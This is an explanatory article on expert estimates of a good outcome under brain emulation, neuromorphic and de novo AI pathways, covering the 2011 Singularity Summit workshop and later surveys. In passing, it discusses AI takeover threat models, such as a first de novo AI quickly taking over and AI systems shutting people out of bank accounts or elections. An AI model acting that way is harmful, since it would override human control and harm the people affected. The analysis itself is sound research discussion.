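# Expert estimates of a good outcome from brain emulation, neuromorphic AI and de novo AI, and the trouble with weighting them by perceived expertise

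## What are the three pathways, and what does a probability of a good outcome mean?

Whole brain emulation, neuromorphic AI and de novo AI are three routes people might take to build the first human-level machine intelligence, a machine at least as capable as a person in most or all kinds of thinking. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). Whole brain emulation (WBE) is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's scanned brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. De novo AI is AI that people design or train from scratch.

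Researchers concerned with the long-run effects of these machines have asked whether the chance of a good outcome depends on which pathway produces them first. In 2011, participants in a small workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, tried to answer this with probabilities. The meaning of such a probability depends on how one distinguishes the pathways and on what kind of number it is.

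### How each pathway would work

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, the applied physicist Eth (2017) distinguishes the three pathways and describes how people would pursue each. He acknowledges that this division is a simplification and that other pathways exist.

WBE has the most definite plan. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation. In the version closest to present methods, which destroys the brain, technicians chemically preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them under electron microscopes. Software then traces each nerve cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one cell signals to another) and estimates how each cell and synapse behaves. A large computer uses the resulting database of parts and connections to simulate the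 brain moment by moment, joined to a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment.

Engineers would need to know the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part responds to the others, but not how the whole brain produces thought. WBE assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail between atoms and whole brain regions, the finer workings stop affecting what happens at larger scales. If no such level exists, WBE is not feasible. Eth doubts that slicing and photographing a brain would be enough, because much of its processing happens inside cells and synapses. He thinks researchers would have to measure that processing in living tissue with probes that do not yet exist.

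The work so far has reached small animals. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, complete wiring diagrams at the level of synapses exist only for organisms such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust for a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons: 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, $200–300 million for the imaging, and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing. Better software has since cut the correction cost sharply, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. A human brain is still some 2,400 times the size of a mouse's, by the reckoning of a 2026 memo on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Will whole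 brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*

For neuromorphic AI, researchers would study the brain and build certain key features of its architecture into a machine. Suppose neuroscientists worked out the rule by which the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns to predict what the eyes will see next. Programmers could write that rule into software, run it on a network that doesn't copy any person's cortex, and fill the gaps in their knowledge with their own algorithms. The machine would use some of the brain's methods but wouldn't have any particular person's memories. Eth expects this route to need more conceptual understanding of the brain than WBE does, but less detail.

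Neuromorphic AI is easy to confuse with neuromorphic computing, which draws on biology for both hardware and software. The philosopher Chirimuuta thinks neuromorphic computing appeals to people largely because a brain uses far less power than a supercomputer. Neuromorphic chips could run de novo AI, and neuromorphic AI could run without them, on ordinary chips.

In Eth's account, de novo AI needs only computing hardware and AI research. Companies already build language models this way, without scanning a brain. Engineers choose the layout of a network with billions of adjustable numbers and train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, changing the numbers slightly after each batch of errors to improve the predictions. Further rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks.

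### Where today's systems fall

Large language models usually count as de novo AI. Eth notes that people often think of de novo AI as an extension of existing machine learning, and these models are the best-known product of machine learning. They are neural networks, a design that began as a much simplified model of nerve cells, and computational neuroscientists have used such networks to study how brain systems work. But their resemblance to the brain is limited. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025), a review, finds whole areas of natural intelligence that AI has yet to capture effectively. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the brain emulation report, calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different from the brain despite the shared vocabulary.

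The training text is a second link with people. A model that has learned from human writing can reproduce human opinions, style and reasoning, and to that extent it resembles its sources more than a program written from mathematical principles would. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on one person's diary to explain why this falls short of emulation. The model might imitate the writer convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. They call the diary model a simulation, which matches a system's outputs. An emulation must also match the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail.

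The other borders are also unclear. Sandberg and Bostrom separate an emulation of one individual from a "species generic" emulation, which would behave and learn as humans typically do without reproducing any particular person. Eth puts a generic brain simulation somewhere between neuromorphic AI and WBE. At the border with de novo AI, LessWrong's entry on *Neuromorphic AI* reserves the term for systems that copy most of their functionality from the human brain, a stricter test than Eth's "certain key features". A machine that took its learning rule from the cortex and everything else from ordinary machine learning could count as neuromorphic under Eth's definition but would not under LessWrong's.

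These differences affect the estimates, because two people who disagree about the odds for neuromorphic AI may have different machines in mind. What people mean by de novo AI can also change over time. The LessWrong entry mentions that de novo AI may allow good theoretical guarantees because of its cleaner design. That description fits a program that people wrote by hand and fully understood much better than it fits a network of billions of trained numbers. An estimate made with the hand-written program in mind does not automatically apply to the trained network, even though both are called de novo AI.

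### Why anyone wanted the numbers

If some pathways are safer than others, the order in which the technologies arrive matters, and people who fund or carry out research have some influence over that order. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues propose this as a general consideration for research funding and regulation. The idea, also called differential technological development, is to change the relative timing of technologies so that those that reduce risk, or can replace a riskier technology, come earlier. The working-paper version gives the preference for low-emission technologies as an existing example. A funder who sped up all three pathways equally would make the first machine arrive sooner without changing which kind it was.

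Some people around the Singularity Summit already leaned towards WBE. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought that WBE would make for a safer entrance to AGI. The majority doesn't show how much safer they thought it would be, which matters because speeding up WBE research has drawbacks of its own. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Whole brain emulation*, is unsure whether faster progress on WBE would be good overall, partly because the same research could help people build neuromorphic AI.

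### What a conditional estimate is

These estimates are conditional probabilities, meaning that they assume something else happens. One example is the chance of a good outcome if whole brain emulation (WBE) comes first. This differs from the chance that WBE comes first and from the overall chance of a good outcome. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, and they leave out other routes and the possibility that nobody ever builds such a machine.

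| Pathway | Chance that it comes first | Chance of a good outcome if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBE | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Neuromorphic AI | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| De novo AI | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| Total | 100% | | 30% |

Each product is the chance that a pathway comes first and the outcome is good. Their sum, 30%, is the overall chance of a good outcome. Suppose extra research shifted ten percentage points of the chance of coming first from de novo AI to WBE and changed nothing else. The products would become 10%, 4% and 18%, and the total would rise to 32%. The gain is only 2 points, even though the two pathways differ by 20 points in the third column, because the research changes which pathway comes first in only one case out of ten.

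Because the two columns are separate, a person can think WBE very unlikely to come first and still rate the outcome highly if it did. That WBE is unlikely to come first is now a common view. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human brain emulation a few decades away, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes it as unlikely to arrive before AGI by other means. Neither view bears directly on how well things would go if emulation did come first.

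An estimate of the chance of a good outcome given that WBE comes first should also account for what that condition implies about the rest of the world. If WBE comes first, that is probably because de novo AI turned out to be unexpectedly hard or because governments spent heavily on brain science, and either circumstance might itself change the odds. The estimate is therefore not quite the same as the chance of a good outcome if a funder pushed WBE to the front in the world as it is now.

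### Where the probabilities come from

A probability for a one-time event, such as the first arrival of human-level machine intelligence, is subjective. It measures how confident a person is, given what that person knows. An insurer can estimate the yearly chance of a fire in a certain kind of house by counting past fires, but a first arrival can happen only once, so there is no series of them to count. Bets are one way to give a subjective probability a definite meaning. Someone who puts an event at 30% should be equally happy with a chance to win a prize if the event happens and a chance to win the same prize by drawing a red ball from an urn of 30 red and 70 white balls.

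Subjective probabilities can still be criticized. One test is calibration, the agreement between a person's stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, and good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gave the region's long-run average every day could be well calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

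Estimates for the three pathways are very hard to check in this way. Only one pathway can come first. If it is de novo AI, nobody will ever find out how things would have gone had WBE come first, so the estimate for WBE can't be scored. Even the pathway that does come first will have only one outcome, perhaps after a long time, and one outcome isn't enough to tell whether 30% was a better estimate than 50%.

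When such data are lacking, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a procedure for getting probabilities from knowledgeable people. Engineers and geologists have used it for rare events such as reactor accidents and volcanic eruptions. Typically the organisers choose the experts, fix the wording of the questions, review the available evidence with them, and collect a probability from each person. Often the experts then compare reasons and revise their answers before the organisers combine them into one figure. The procedure makes existing judgement explicit so that others can examine and act on it, but it adds no new observations of the event.

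Sandberg and Bostrom describe a similar exercise, a very small and informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford on how much detail a brain emulation would need. Most attendees favoured a range from models of individual firing neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two thought that coarser models might do, and two thought that early emulations might have to include the states of protein complexes. Laboratories can test these guesses, first in worms and flies. People who estimate the chance of a good outcome have no such experiment to check their guesses against, and they may not agree on what they are estimating. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2011 workshop, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, one commenter asked whether a "win", the workshop's word for a good outcome, included partial wins.

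## What did the 2011 Singularity Summit workshop ask, and what did it conclude?

After the 2011 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop on whether humanity should speed up the technologies that lead to WBE. The Institute, a research charity, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two of its researchers, Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, published the results in a short report in 2012.

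The participants estimated the chance of a good outcome for different pathways and tentatively concluded that humanity should not speed up whole brain emulation (WBE). The deciding argument was that faster WBE research would probably lead to superintelligence (machines far more capable than people) sooner. The estimates alone did not settle the question.

### Two earlier polls

Many people in the same circle had wanted WBE to come first. In an informal poll after the 2009 Summit, the vast majority thought WBE was the safer way to reach AGI. Salamon started from that poll in a talk at a 2011 conference on AGI, where she considered three ways emulations could make a positive result easier to reach.

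Two people later wrote about what appears to be the same 2009 workshop. One said that every attendee wanted brain emulation to arrive before AGI. The other, who had been there, said that almost everyone did, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this second account, the exceptions were people who were trying to build AGI and were not working on Friendly AI, the Institute's term for AI designed to be good for humanity. The near-unanimity therefore partly reflects who attended.

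The first writer also had the impression that the wish came mainly from fear of a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump from human-level AI to something far more capable, rather than from optimism about emulation. Some years later, Eth gave reasons why that fear would favour WBE. The first de novo AI might be much more capable than the smartest people and might quickly take over. An emulation would begin at about the level of the person whose brain it copied, and the brain's messy architecture would make the emulation hard to improve quickly, so people would have more time to notice if it was dangerous and stop it. They could also screen it for antisocial tendencies with psychological and psychiatric methods, which may not work on a machine with no human traits.

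An emulation could still be unsafe. 80,000 Hours points out that its human motives might not last in a strange digital environment, and that people can be selfish and cruel to begin with. A participant in 2009 could have accepted both points and still preferred whole brain emulation to the alternatives.

The 2009 poll also doesn't show how many participants worried that funding WBE research would mostly help people build neuromorphic AI. Participants in the 2011 workshop had to consider this possibility because their question was about research as well as which machine would be best.

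The second poll took place some months before the workshop, at the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held the conference from 14 to 17 January 2011. The programme ranged well beyond AI, and the first day was about the philosopher Tim Bayne's book on the unity of consciousness. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that the organisers polled participants about machine intelligence on 16 January and received 35 completed surveys, a response rate of about 41%.

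One question was what form the first machine intelligence would take. The 32 people who answered split 8, 12 and 12 among three options, so whichever option is right, at least 20 of them chose another.

These counts are not probabilities. If all 32 people had thought the same option 40% likely and the other two 30% likely each, they would have voted unanimously for something each of them thought would probably not happen. Likewise, a count of 12 out of 32 doesn't show how sure those 12 were. Unlike the 2009 question, the Oxford question was about which kind of machine would come first, not how well things would go afterwards.

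### What the workshop estimated

The 2011 participants considered which pathway would come first and estimated the probability of a win if a particular pathway came first. The group averages gave more weight to participants with greater perceived expertise.

One of the resulting figures is a roughly 14% chance of a win if de novo AI came first. Readers quoted this figure when they discussed the report online, but not the matching figures for WBE and neuromorphic AI, so it is unconfirmed how far apart the group placed the three pathways. It is also unconfirmed how many people gave estimates, exactly how the questions were worded, and who judged each participant's expertise and how.

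The 14% estimate covered de novo AI "(Friendly AI or not)", so it averages over careful and careless projects. People can reach the same average from very different beliefs about the two cases. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Chance that the first de novo AI comes from a Friendly AI project | Chance of a win if it does | Chance of a win if it doesn't | Overall chance of a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
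| First participant | 20% | 60% | 2.5% | 14% |
| Second participant | 10% | 95% | 5% | 14% |

The first participant thinks a Friendly AI project has a fair chance of coming first but may well fail even then, while the second thinks it would almost certainly succeed if it came first but probably won't. If extra funding made such a project ten percentage points more likely to come first, the first participant's overall estimate would rise by about 6 points and the second's by 9. Both gave de novo AI an overall estimate of 14%, so that number alone doesn't show a disagreement that matters a good deal to anyone deciding what to fund.

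The workshop report also argued that neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before WBE. One reader could not follow the reasoning. The reader granted that simulated neurons will certainly exist before a simulated brain, but objected that a neuron is only a component. In the reader's view, getting from simulated neurons to neuromorphic AI should be about as hard as getting from transistors to ordinary AI, and knowing something about how the brain works would help only a little.

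Another reader replied that evolution had already shaped neurons for building intelligence, which isn't true of transistors. The brain is also a working example of how to put the parts together. Some of its subsystems are simpler than others, so researchers could very likely simulate the simpler ones before the whole brain.

The reply makes it plausible that partial knowledge of the brain will be useful early. It doesn't show that a few simulated subsystems would add up to human-level intelligence, which would have to happen for neuromorphic AI to arrive before WBE. WBE needs less understanding of how the brain thinks, but Eth presumes that it needs more computing power because it has to simulate so much detail. If scanners and computers improve quickly but the brain's principles stay obscure, WBE could still come first.

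The order of arrival mattered to the workshop's question because many people regard neuromorphic AI as the worst of the three. In Eth's summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued that a neuromorphic machine would be messier than a de novo one, which would make it harder to give it the intended values. It would also lack the compassion that an emulation would inherit from a decent person. On this view, funding WBE would be counterproductive if it mostly led to neuromorphic AI.

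### The tiebreaker

WBE might be relatively safe to have first, as the 2009 majority believed, but research towards it might not make it come first, because neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive earlier. To decide between these considerations, the group turned to timelines, the field's term for how soon advanced AI will arrive. Salamon and Muehlhauser called timelines the most important "tiebreaker".

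The group argued that work on WBE-related technology would, if anything, cause people to create machine superintelligence sooner, and that, all else being equal, an earlier arrival seems to lower the chance of a win. It therefore concluded that humanity should not accelerate the technology.

The group would not have needed a tiebreaker if the estimates for the pathways, together with the likely order of arrival, had come out strongly for or against WBE research. The workshop's numbers therefore don't show that WBE is a bad bet.

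The timing argument holds only "all else being equal", and WBE research might change which pathway comes first as well as when the first machine arrives. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that the change in order raised the overall chance of a win by 2 percentage points and the earlier date lowered it by 1. The research would then be worth speeding up. If the change in order had no effect, a loss of even a tenth of a point from the earlier date would be enough to decide against it. The timing argument can settle the decision only where the research has little effect on the order, or where nobody can tell whether that effect would help or harm.

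One strength of the argument is that it doesn't depend on when superintelligence will arrive. Its premises are that research makes superintelligence arrive sooner and that its arriving sooner is worse. A person who had no idea whether it was 20 or 200 years away could accept both. This was useful to a group whose hosts distrusted predicted dates. A Singularity Institute draft on the prospects for human-level AI had warned that anyone with a gut feeling about when digital intelligence would arrive was probably wrong.

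The second premise is a judgement, though, as the report's use of "seem" indicates. The usual reason for believing it is that people need time to work out how to make such a machine safe. The premise would fail if the extra years went mostly into making AI more powerful, or if some other disaster was likely to strike in the meantime.

Salamon and Muehlhauser admitted "many shortcomings in the design" of the elicitation and described the conclusion as the group's "current collective best guess" based on the considerations it had evaluated so far. The Institute's draft that warned against gut feelings about dates had also said that expert elicitation was not proven useful for long-term forecasting.

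The same draft suggests why they would try anyway. It says that people will either encourage WBE development or not, and that how this choice turns out depends partly on whether AI arrives soon. Someone who refuses to estimate still ends up doing one or the other. This is a fair reason to think the question through and write down a best guess, though it doesn't make the guess more accurate.

### Does the argument count against de novo AI as well?

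When the Institute published the report, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked about the tiebreaker. If humanity should not accelerate WBE because that would bring superintelligence sooner, wasn't the same true of de novo AI?

The reply was that he was correct. Slowing de novo AI relative to safer work was a key part of the differential technological progress that the Institute recommended, and its researchers had already argued for it in print. One of the two works cited was a chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) on what would follow human-level AI. It discusses an "intelligence explosion", in which human-level AI leads fairly quickly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, and ends with recommendations for raising the likelihood of a controlled explosion relative to an uncontrolled one.

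As Dai's question illustrates, the timing argument counts against faster progress on any pathway that ends in superintelligence, so it cannot by itself show that funding WBE is worse than funding de novo AI. A funder choosing between them would have to ask which one brings superintelligence forward more, then return to the estimates for each pathway. The argument is strongest for someone who could also leave the money unspent or spend it on something else.

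Dai took the answer to mean that the workshop had not ruled out speeding up selected topics within a field, and a reply on the paper's behalf confirmed this. The Institute wanted faster work on some parts of de novo AI, such as decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. Dai then listed what he saw as the remaining options: pushing the parts of WBE research that help neuromorphic AI least, pushing Friendly AI ahead of de novo AI in general, or pushing intelligence amplification, which means making people more intelligent.

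He was doubtful about Friendly AI. He said he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. The only safe topics he could see were ethics and the study of how philosophy makes progress, and he didn't think more money would speed up either one much. He suspected that WBE research offered more opportunities of the right kind, though he said he knew much less about it. So he might have supported some parts of WBE research, despite his "no" to WBE as a whole.

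### Is it worth waiting for emulation?

Dai's remark about decision theory led to a long disagreement with another commenter over what WBE would change if it came first. Both agreed with the workshop report's claim that some futures with WBE would allow people to develop Friendly AI much more reliably than anyone could before WBE.

The reason is that software can run faster than a living brain, so emulated researchers could do a great deal of work in a short time. The commenter thought people had at most 150 years to solve the problem before WBE, and more likely 50 to 80, whereas a group that dominated WBE could spend thousands of subjective years on it. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people. At that rate, an emulated researcher could do 3,000 years of thinking in three calendar years.

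The commenter objected that everyone else would get the same speed. If emulated researchers worked on both friendly and unfriendly AI, both projects would finish sooner and neither would gain on the other. WBE would help only if people who cared about safety controlled most of the emulations, and the commenter thought this no more likely than solving Friendly AI without emulations.

Dai answered that the two races differ in how large a lead the safer side needs. Friendly AI is much harder to build than AI that merely works, so in a race before WBE, Friendly AI researchers would need far more talent and computing power than everyone else. In a race to build WBE, all sides face roughly the same task, so a small lead might be enough. The winner would also have no pressing reason to build a more powerful AI at once. They would have plenty of subjective time to stop and think, and might decide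 that Friendly AI was the best next step.

The commenter wasn't persuaded, arguing that getting more resources than all other AI efforts combined would still be unlikely and that people might rush ahead out of stupidity. The commenter thought the choice depended on how hard the problems are. If AGI is easy, someone will probably build it before WBE exists, so safety work has to happen now. If AGI is very hard, Friendly AI is very hard too, and the best hope is in the period after WBE.

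Neither of them could test these claims, but their disagreement shows that an estimate of the chance of a win if WBE comes first is mostly an estimate of what happens next, especially who controls the emulations when someone starts to build something more powerful. 80,000 Hours argues that emulations may turn out less intelligent than other kinds of AI, so people may go on to build those as well, and humanity would then have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Two participants who agree on how safe a single emulated person would be could therefore give very different estimates for the WBE pathway.

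In the same exchange, the commenter challenged the premise that sooner is worse. The commenter supposed that without Friendly AI a catastrophe is bound to happen eventually, so bringing it forward would not make it any more likely in the end. If a project moved the catastrophe ten years closer but had a 2% chance of producing Friendly AI, it would cut the long-run risk from 100% to 98%. On that supposition, the reduction in risk would justify the earlier date.

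Dai's position depended on rejecting the supposition. He wanted to pause work on Friendly AI only until WBE or intelligence amplification arrived, because he expected the problem to be easier then. He thought the present chance of success was so small that even a slight increase in the risk of unfriendly AI coming first would outweigh it. His view supports the workshop's second premise, that time is valuable. It fits less well with the workshop's conclusion, since anyone waiting for WBE has some reason to want it soon.

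Readers of the workshop report could see the group's conclusions but only part of the thinking behind them. When one reader complained that the community was neglecting strategy, someone on the Singularity Institute's side replied that almost none of its strategy work had been published. Researchers there and at the Future of Humanity Institute had spent thousands of hours in discussion, and much of the result was to appear in a book that Bostrom was still writing.

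One of the two people in the exchange about waiting for WBE noticed that the workshop's figure of 14% made both of them look much more pessimistic than the average participant, and asked whether they should adjust their estimates towards the workshop's, or the other way round.

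## What have later surveys asked about AI outcomes and pathways?

No known study since 2011 has asked one group for the chance of a good outcome under each of the three pathways, which was the workshop's central question. Some researchers have instead asked how good or bad the arrival of human-level machine intelligence would be, whatever its type, and others have asked which type will come first.

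### Two questions to the same people

Soon after the workshop, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the same people both kinds of question. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2014) reports answers from 170 of the 549 people they invited. They invited attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field.

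One question was which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and respondents could tick several from a list. About 48% ticked cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks and 29% whole brain emulation. In the AGI group, 46% ticked emulation, but none of the most-cited authors did.

Respondents who ticked an option were not estimating which pathway would come first. Someone might tick cognitive science because it would help people design neuromorphic AI or suggest ideas for de novo AI. The answers also predate today's large language models.

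Müller and Bostrom then asked respondents to suppose that human-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity or its prospects. These are the rounded average answers for all respondents and for two of the groups.

| | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
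|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Most-cited authors | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |

The figure to compare with the workshop's 14% for de novo AI depends on what counts as a win. It is 24% if only extremely good outcomes count, and 52% if outcomes that are good on balance count too. So the higher numbers aren't evidence that these respondents were more hopeful than the workshop's participants.

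The top row counts every respondent equally, but 72 of the 170 came from the AGI conferences and only 29 from the group of most-cited authors. Readers who judge expertise by citations would put the chance of catastrophe at 8%, while those who think people who study AGI know more about it would put it at 24%. Both would be relying on perceived expertise, since nobody had scored either group's forecasts.

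The two questions were also separate. Respondents who ticked whole brain emulation still gave a single set of probabilities for the outcomes of human-level machine intelligence, however it came about, so their answers don't show whether they thought emulation would make a catastrophe less likely.

### Machine-learning authors on the long run

The research group AI Impacts has put a similar outcome question to a much larger sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts published a newer edition in September 2026.

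About 68% of respondents thought a good outcome from superhuman AI was more likely than a bad one, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Much of the uncertainty is therefore within individual respondents, so counting optimists and pessimists doesn't capture it.

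The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%. The mean is higher because a minority gave much larger numbers. Grace and colleagues weighted all respondents equally, with no extra weight for senior researchers or people who had studied the risks. Their sample still depends on a judgement about expertise, because they surveyed only people who had published at certain venues. They also varied the wording of some questions, which affected the answers.

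*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) compares the dates from successive editions of the survey. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2023, the date was 2047. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years. If respondents shared the workshop's premise that an earlier arrival is worse, one might expect that probability to have risen. This is only a weak test of the premise, because different people answered each time and respondents tend to choose round numbers such as 5%, which can keep the median the same even when other answers change.

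The surveys define the machines by what they can do. In the later editions, high-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a brain emulation that met this standard would count. But the respondents publish on machine learning, and most of them probably pictured machine learning systems. Their answers are therefore likely closer to an estimate for de novo AI than to an average over the three pathways.

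### Brain simulation against machine learning

Caviola and Saad named the pathways in their survey, although its subject was consciousness. In February and March 2025 they questioned 67 people about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. A machine that could do every human job but felt nothing would not count. Caviola and Saad told participants to consider only systems that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical person.

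The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle. Participants then estimated this separately for different types of system, along with how likely each type was to be the first digital mind. The table gives the median answers. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up to 100%.

| | Could in principle have subjective experience | Will be the first digital mind |
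|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine-learning systems | 70% | 50% |
| Other systems, such as neuromorphic or quantum ones | 85% | 10% |
| Nobody ever creates a digital mind | | 20% |

The order reverses between the columns. A simulation that copies the workings of a conscious brain seems likely to copy whatever makes it conscious. But machine-learning systems already exist and attract most of the investment. Participants noted that earlier brain simulation projects, including parts of the European Human Brain Project, had failed to meet their goals. Some expected AI to speed up work on emulation, which would put emulation after AGI.

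The third row is not an estimate for neuromorphic AI. Caviola and Saad describe neuromorphic architectures as unconventional, brain-inspired computing, which is closer to neuromorphic chips. They group these architectures with quantum computers and gave participants no definition of either. One participant might have put a program that ran the cortex's learning rule on ordinary chips under machine learning, while another put it under "other".

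The forecasting website Metaculus has a question closer to the 2011 workshop's, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016). As of October 2025, 434 forecasters together gave emulation a 1.3% chance. This estimate is conditional on an emulation or another human-level digital intelligence existing before 2060, because otherwise the question has no yes-or-no answer.

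The 1.3% and the 15% from the digital minds survey are compatible. Suppose someone is sure that a machine-learning system will reach human-level intelligence in 2035, doubts that such systems can feel anything, and expects the first brain emulation in 2090. That person would give emulation almost no chance of being the first human-level intelligence but a high chance of being the first digital mind.

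While working through the types, one participant began to suspect that their earlier answer about whether digital minds are possible had really been about machine learning, and that considering emulation should raise it. Caviola and Saad infer that some other early answers may have been too low for the same reason. Respondents to a general question about AI outcomes could likewise be thinking of one pathway without noticing.

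### How the answers varied with expertise

*Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked participants to choose the field that best described their expertise. The resulting groups differed widely on the chance that someone will create a digital mind by 2040.

| Self-described expertise | Participants | Median chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds research | 18 | 50.5% |
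| AI research or policy | 18 | 50% |
| Philosophy, science or social science | 20 | 35% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 15% |

The overall median was 40%, with every participant counted equally. It would move towards 50% if those who know the subject best counted for more, and towards 15% if professional forecasters did, though the 15% figure comes from seven people.

Participants also guessed the median answer of their own group. The AI experts guessed 32% on average when the true figure was 50%, and the forecasters guessed 30% when theirs was 15%. So even within one field, a person's impression of what other experts believe can be a poor substitute for asking them. Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for the AI experts' error, including social pressure against expressing short timelines and a sample skewed towards people who held them.

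The organisers warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important are probably overrepresented in the sample. They recruited partly through digital minds research groups and AI safety organisations. When participants rated how connected they were to the communities around LessWrong and two related forums, on a scale from 1 to 7, the median answer was 7.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues ran a larger survey of 582 AI researchers. The median estimate was a 25% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034, which is between the 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 that Caviola and Saad found, and so gives some support to their dates. But the survey covered only AI systems and did not explicitly include brain simulations, so it can't be used to check the comparison between pathways.

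### Asking whether it would be good

Caviola and Saad asked one question about outcomes that specified a pathway. They told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to rate the total welfare of all digital minds ten years later on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). Answers leaned slightly positive, with no consensus.

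This question asked for a rating of the machines' welfare, whereas the 2011 question asked for the probability of a win, which concerned the long-run future as a whole. Participants did not rate a world in which an emulation came first, so the machine-learning answer can't be compared with one for emulation. Caviola and Saad suggest that future surveys could ask people to assume a specific type of digital mind, such as conscious whole brain emulations.

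They also asked whether a ban on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, ignoring problems of enforcement. The median was 5 on a scale where 7 meant definitely good, and only 8 of 65 people thought it would be bad. Supporters wanted time to prepare. One argument against the ban was that digital minds might have more human-like values and motives than other AI, so a ban could push developers towards less human-like systems that are harder to align with human goals. This resembles the older case for preferring emulation, but the ban would cover every type of digital mind, so the answers don't show what participants thought of emulation research in particular.

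### Questions that would change a forecast

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), mainly at the Forecasting Research Institute, took a different approach in *Conditional Trees*. They looked for earlier events that would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might happen on the way to an outcome, with the outcome's probability revised after each one.

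The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with strong records in scored short-term forecasting. Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, which the team defined as the human population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewee then named reasonably likely events that would change that probability, usually one for each of three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, and estimated the risk again assuming each had happened.

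Most of these events were described too vaguely for anyone to tell later whether they had occurred. A writing team turned them into 75 questions, nearly all with explicit criteria. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet.

A panel of eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and the team used their answers to choose a shorter list. The panel spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. For every question, panel members estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of extinction if it did.

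The team scored the questions from these answers. Let *p* be a forecaster's present probability of extinction and *q* the chance that the event happens. Let *p*₁ be the probability of extinction if it happens and *p*₀ the probability if it doesn't. The uncertainty in a probability is its entropy, *H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is one half. The score is

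[*H*(*p*) − *q* *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) *H*(*p*₀)] / *H*(*p*).

This is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that learning the answer would remove, on average. An event scores well if it is fairly likely and would change the forecast a lot.

One panel member put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, gave the question about bank accounts and elections a 0.5% chance of a yes, and would have raised the probability of extinction to 10% if the answer were yes. The probabilities for yes and no, weighted by likelihood, have to average 0.1%, so the probability of extinction after a no is about 0.05%. This gives the question a score of about 25%, which is very high. The panel's average score for the question was 3.6%, and this person accounted for most of it.

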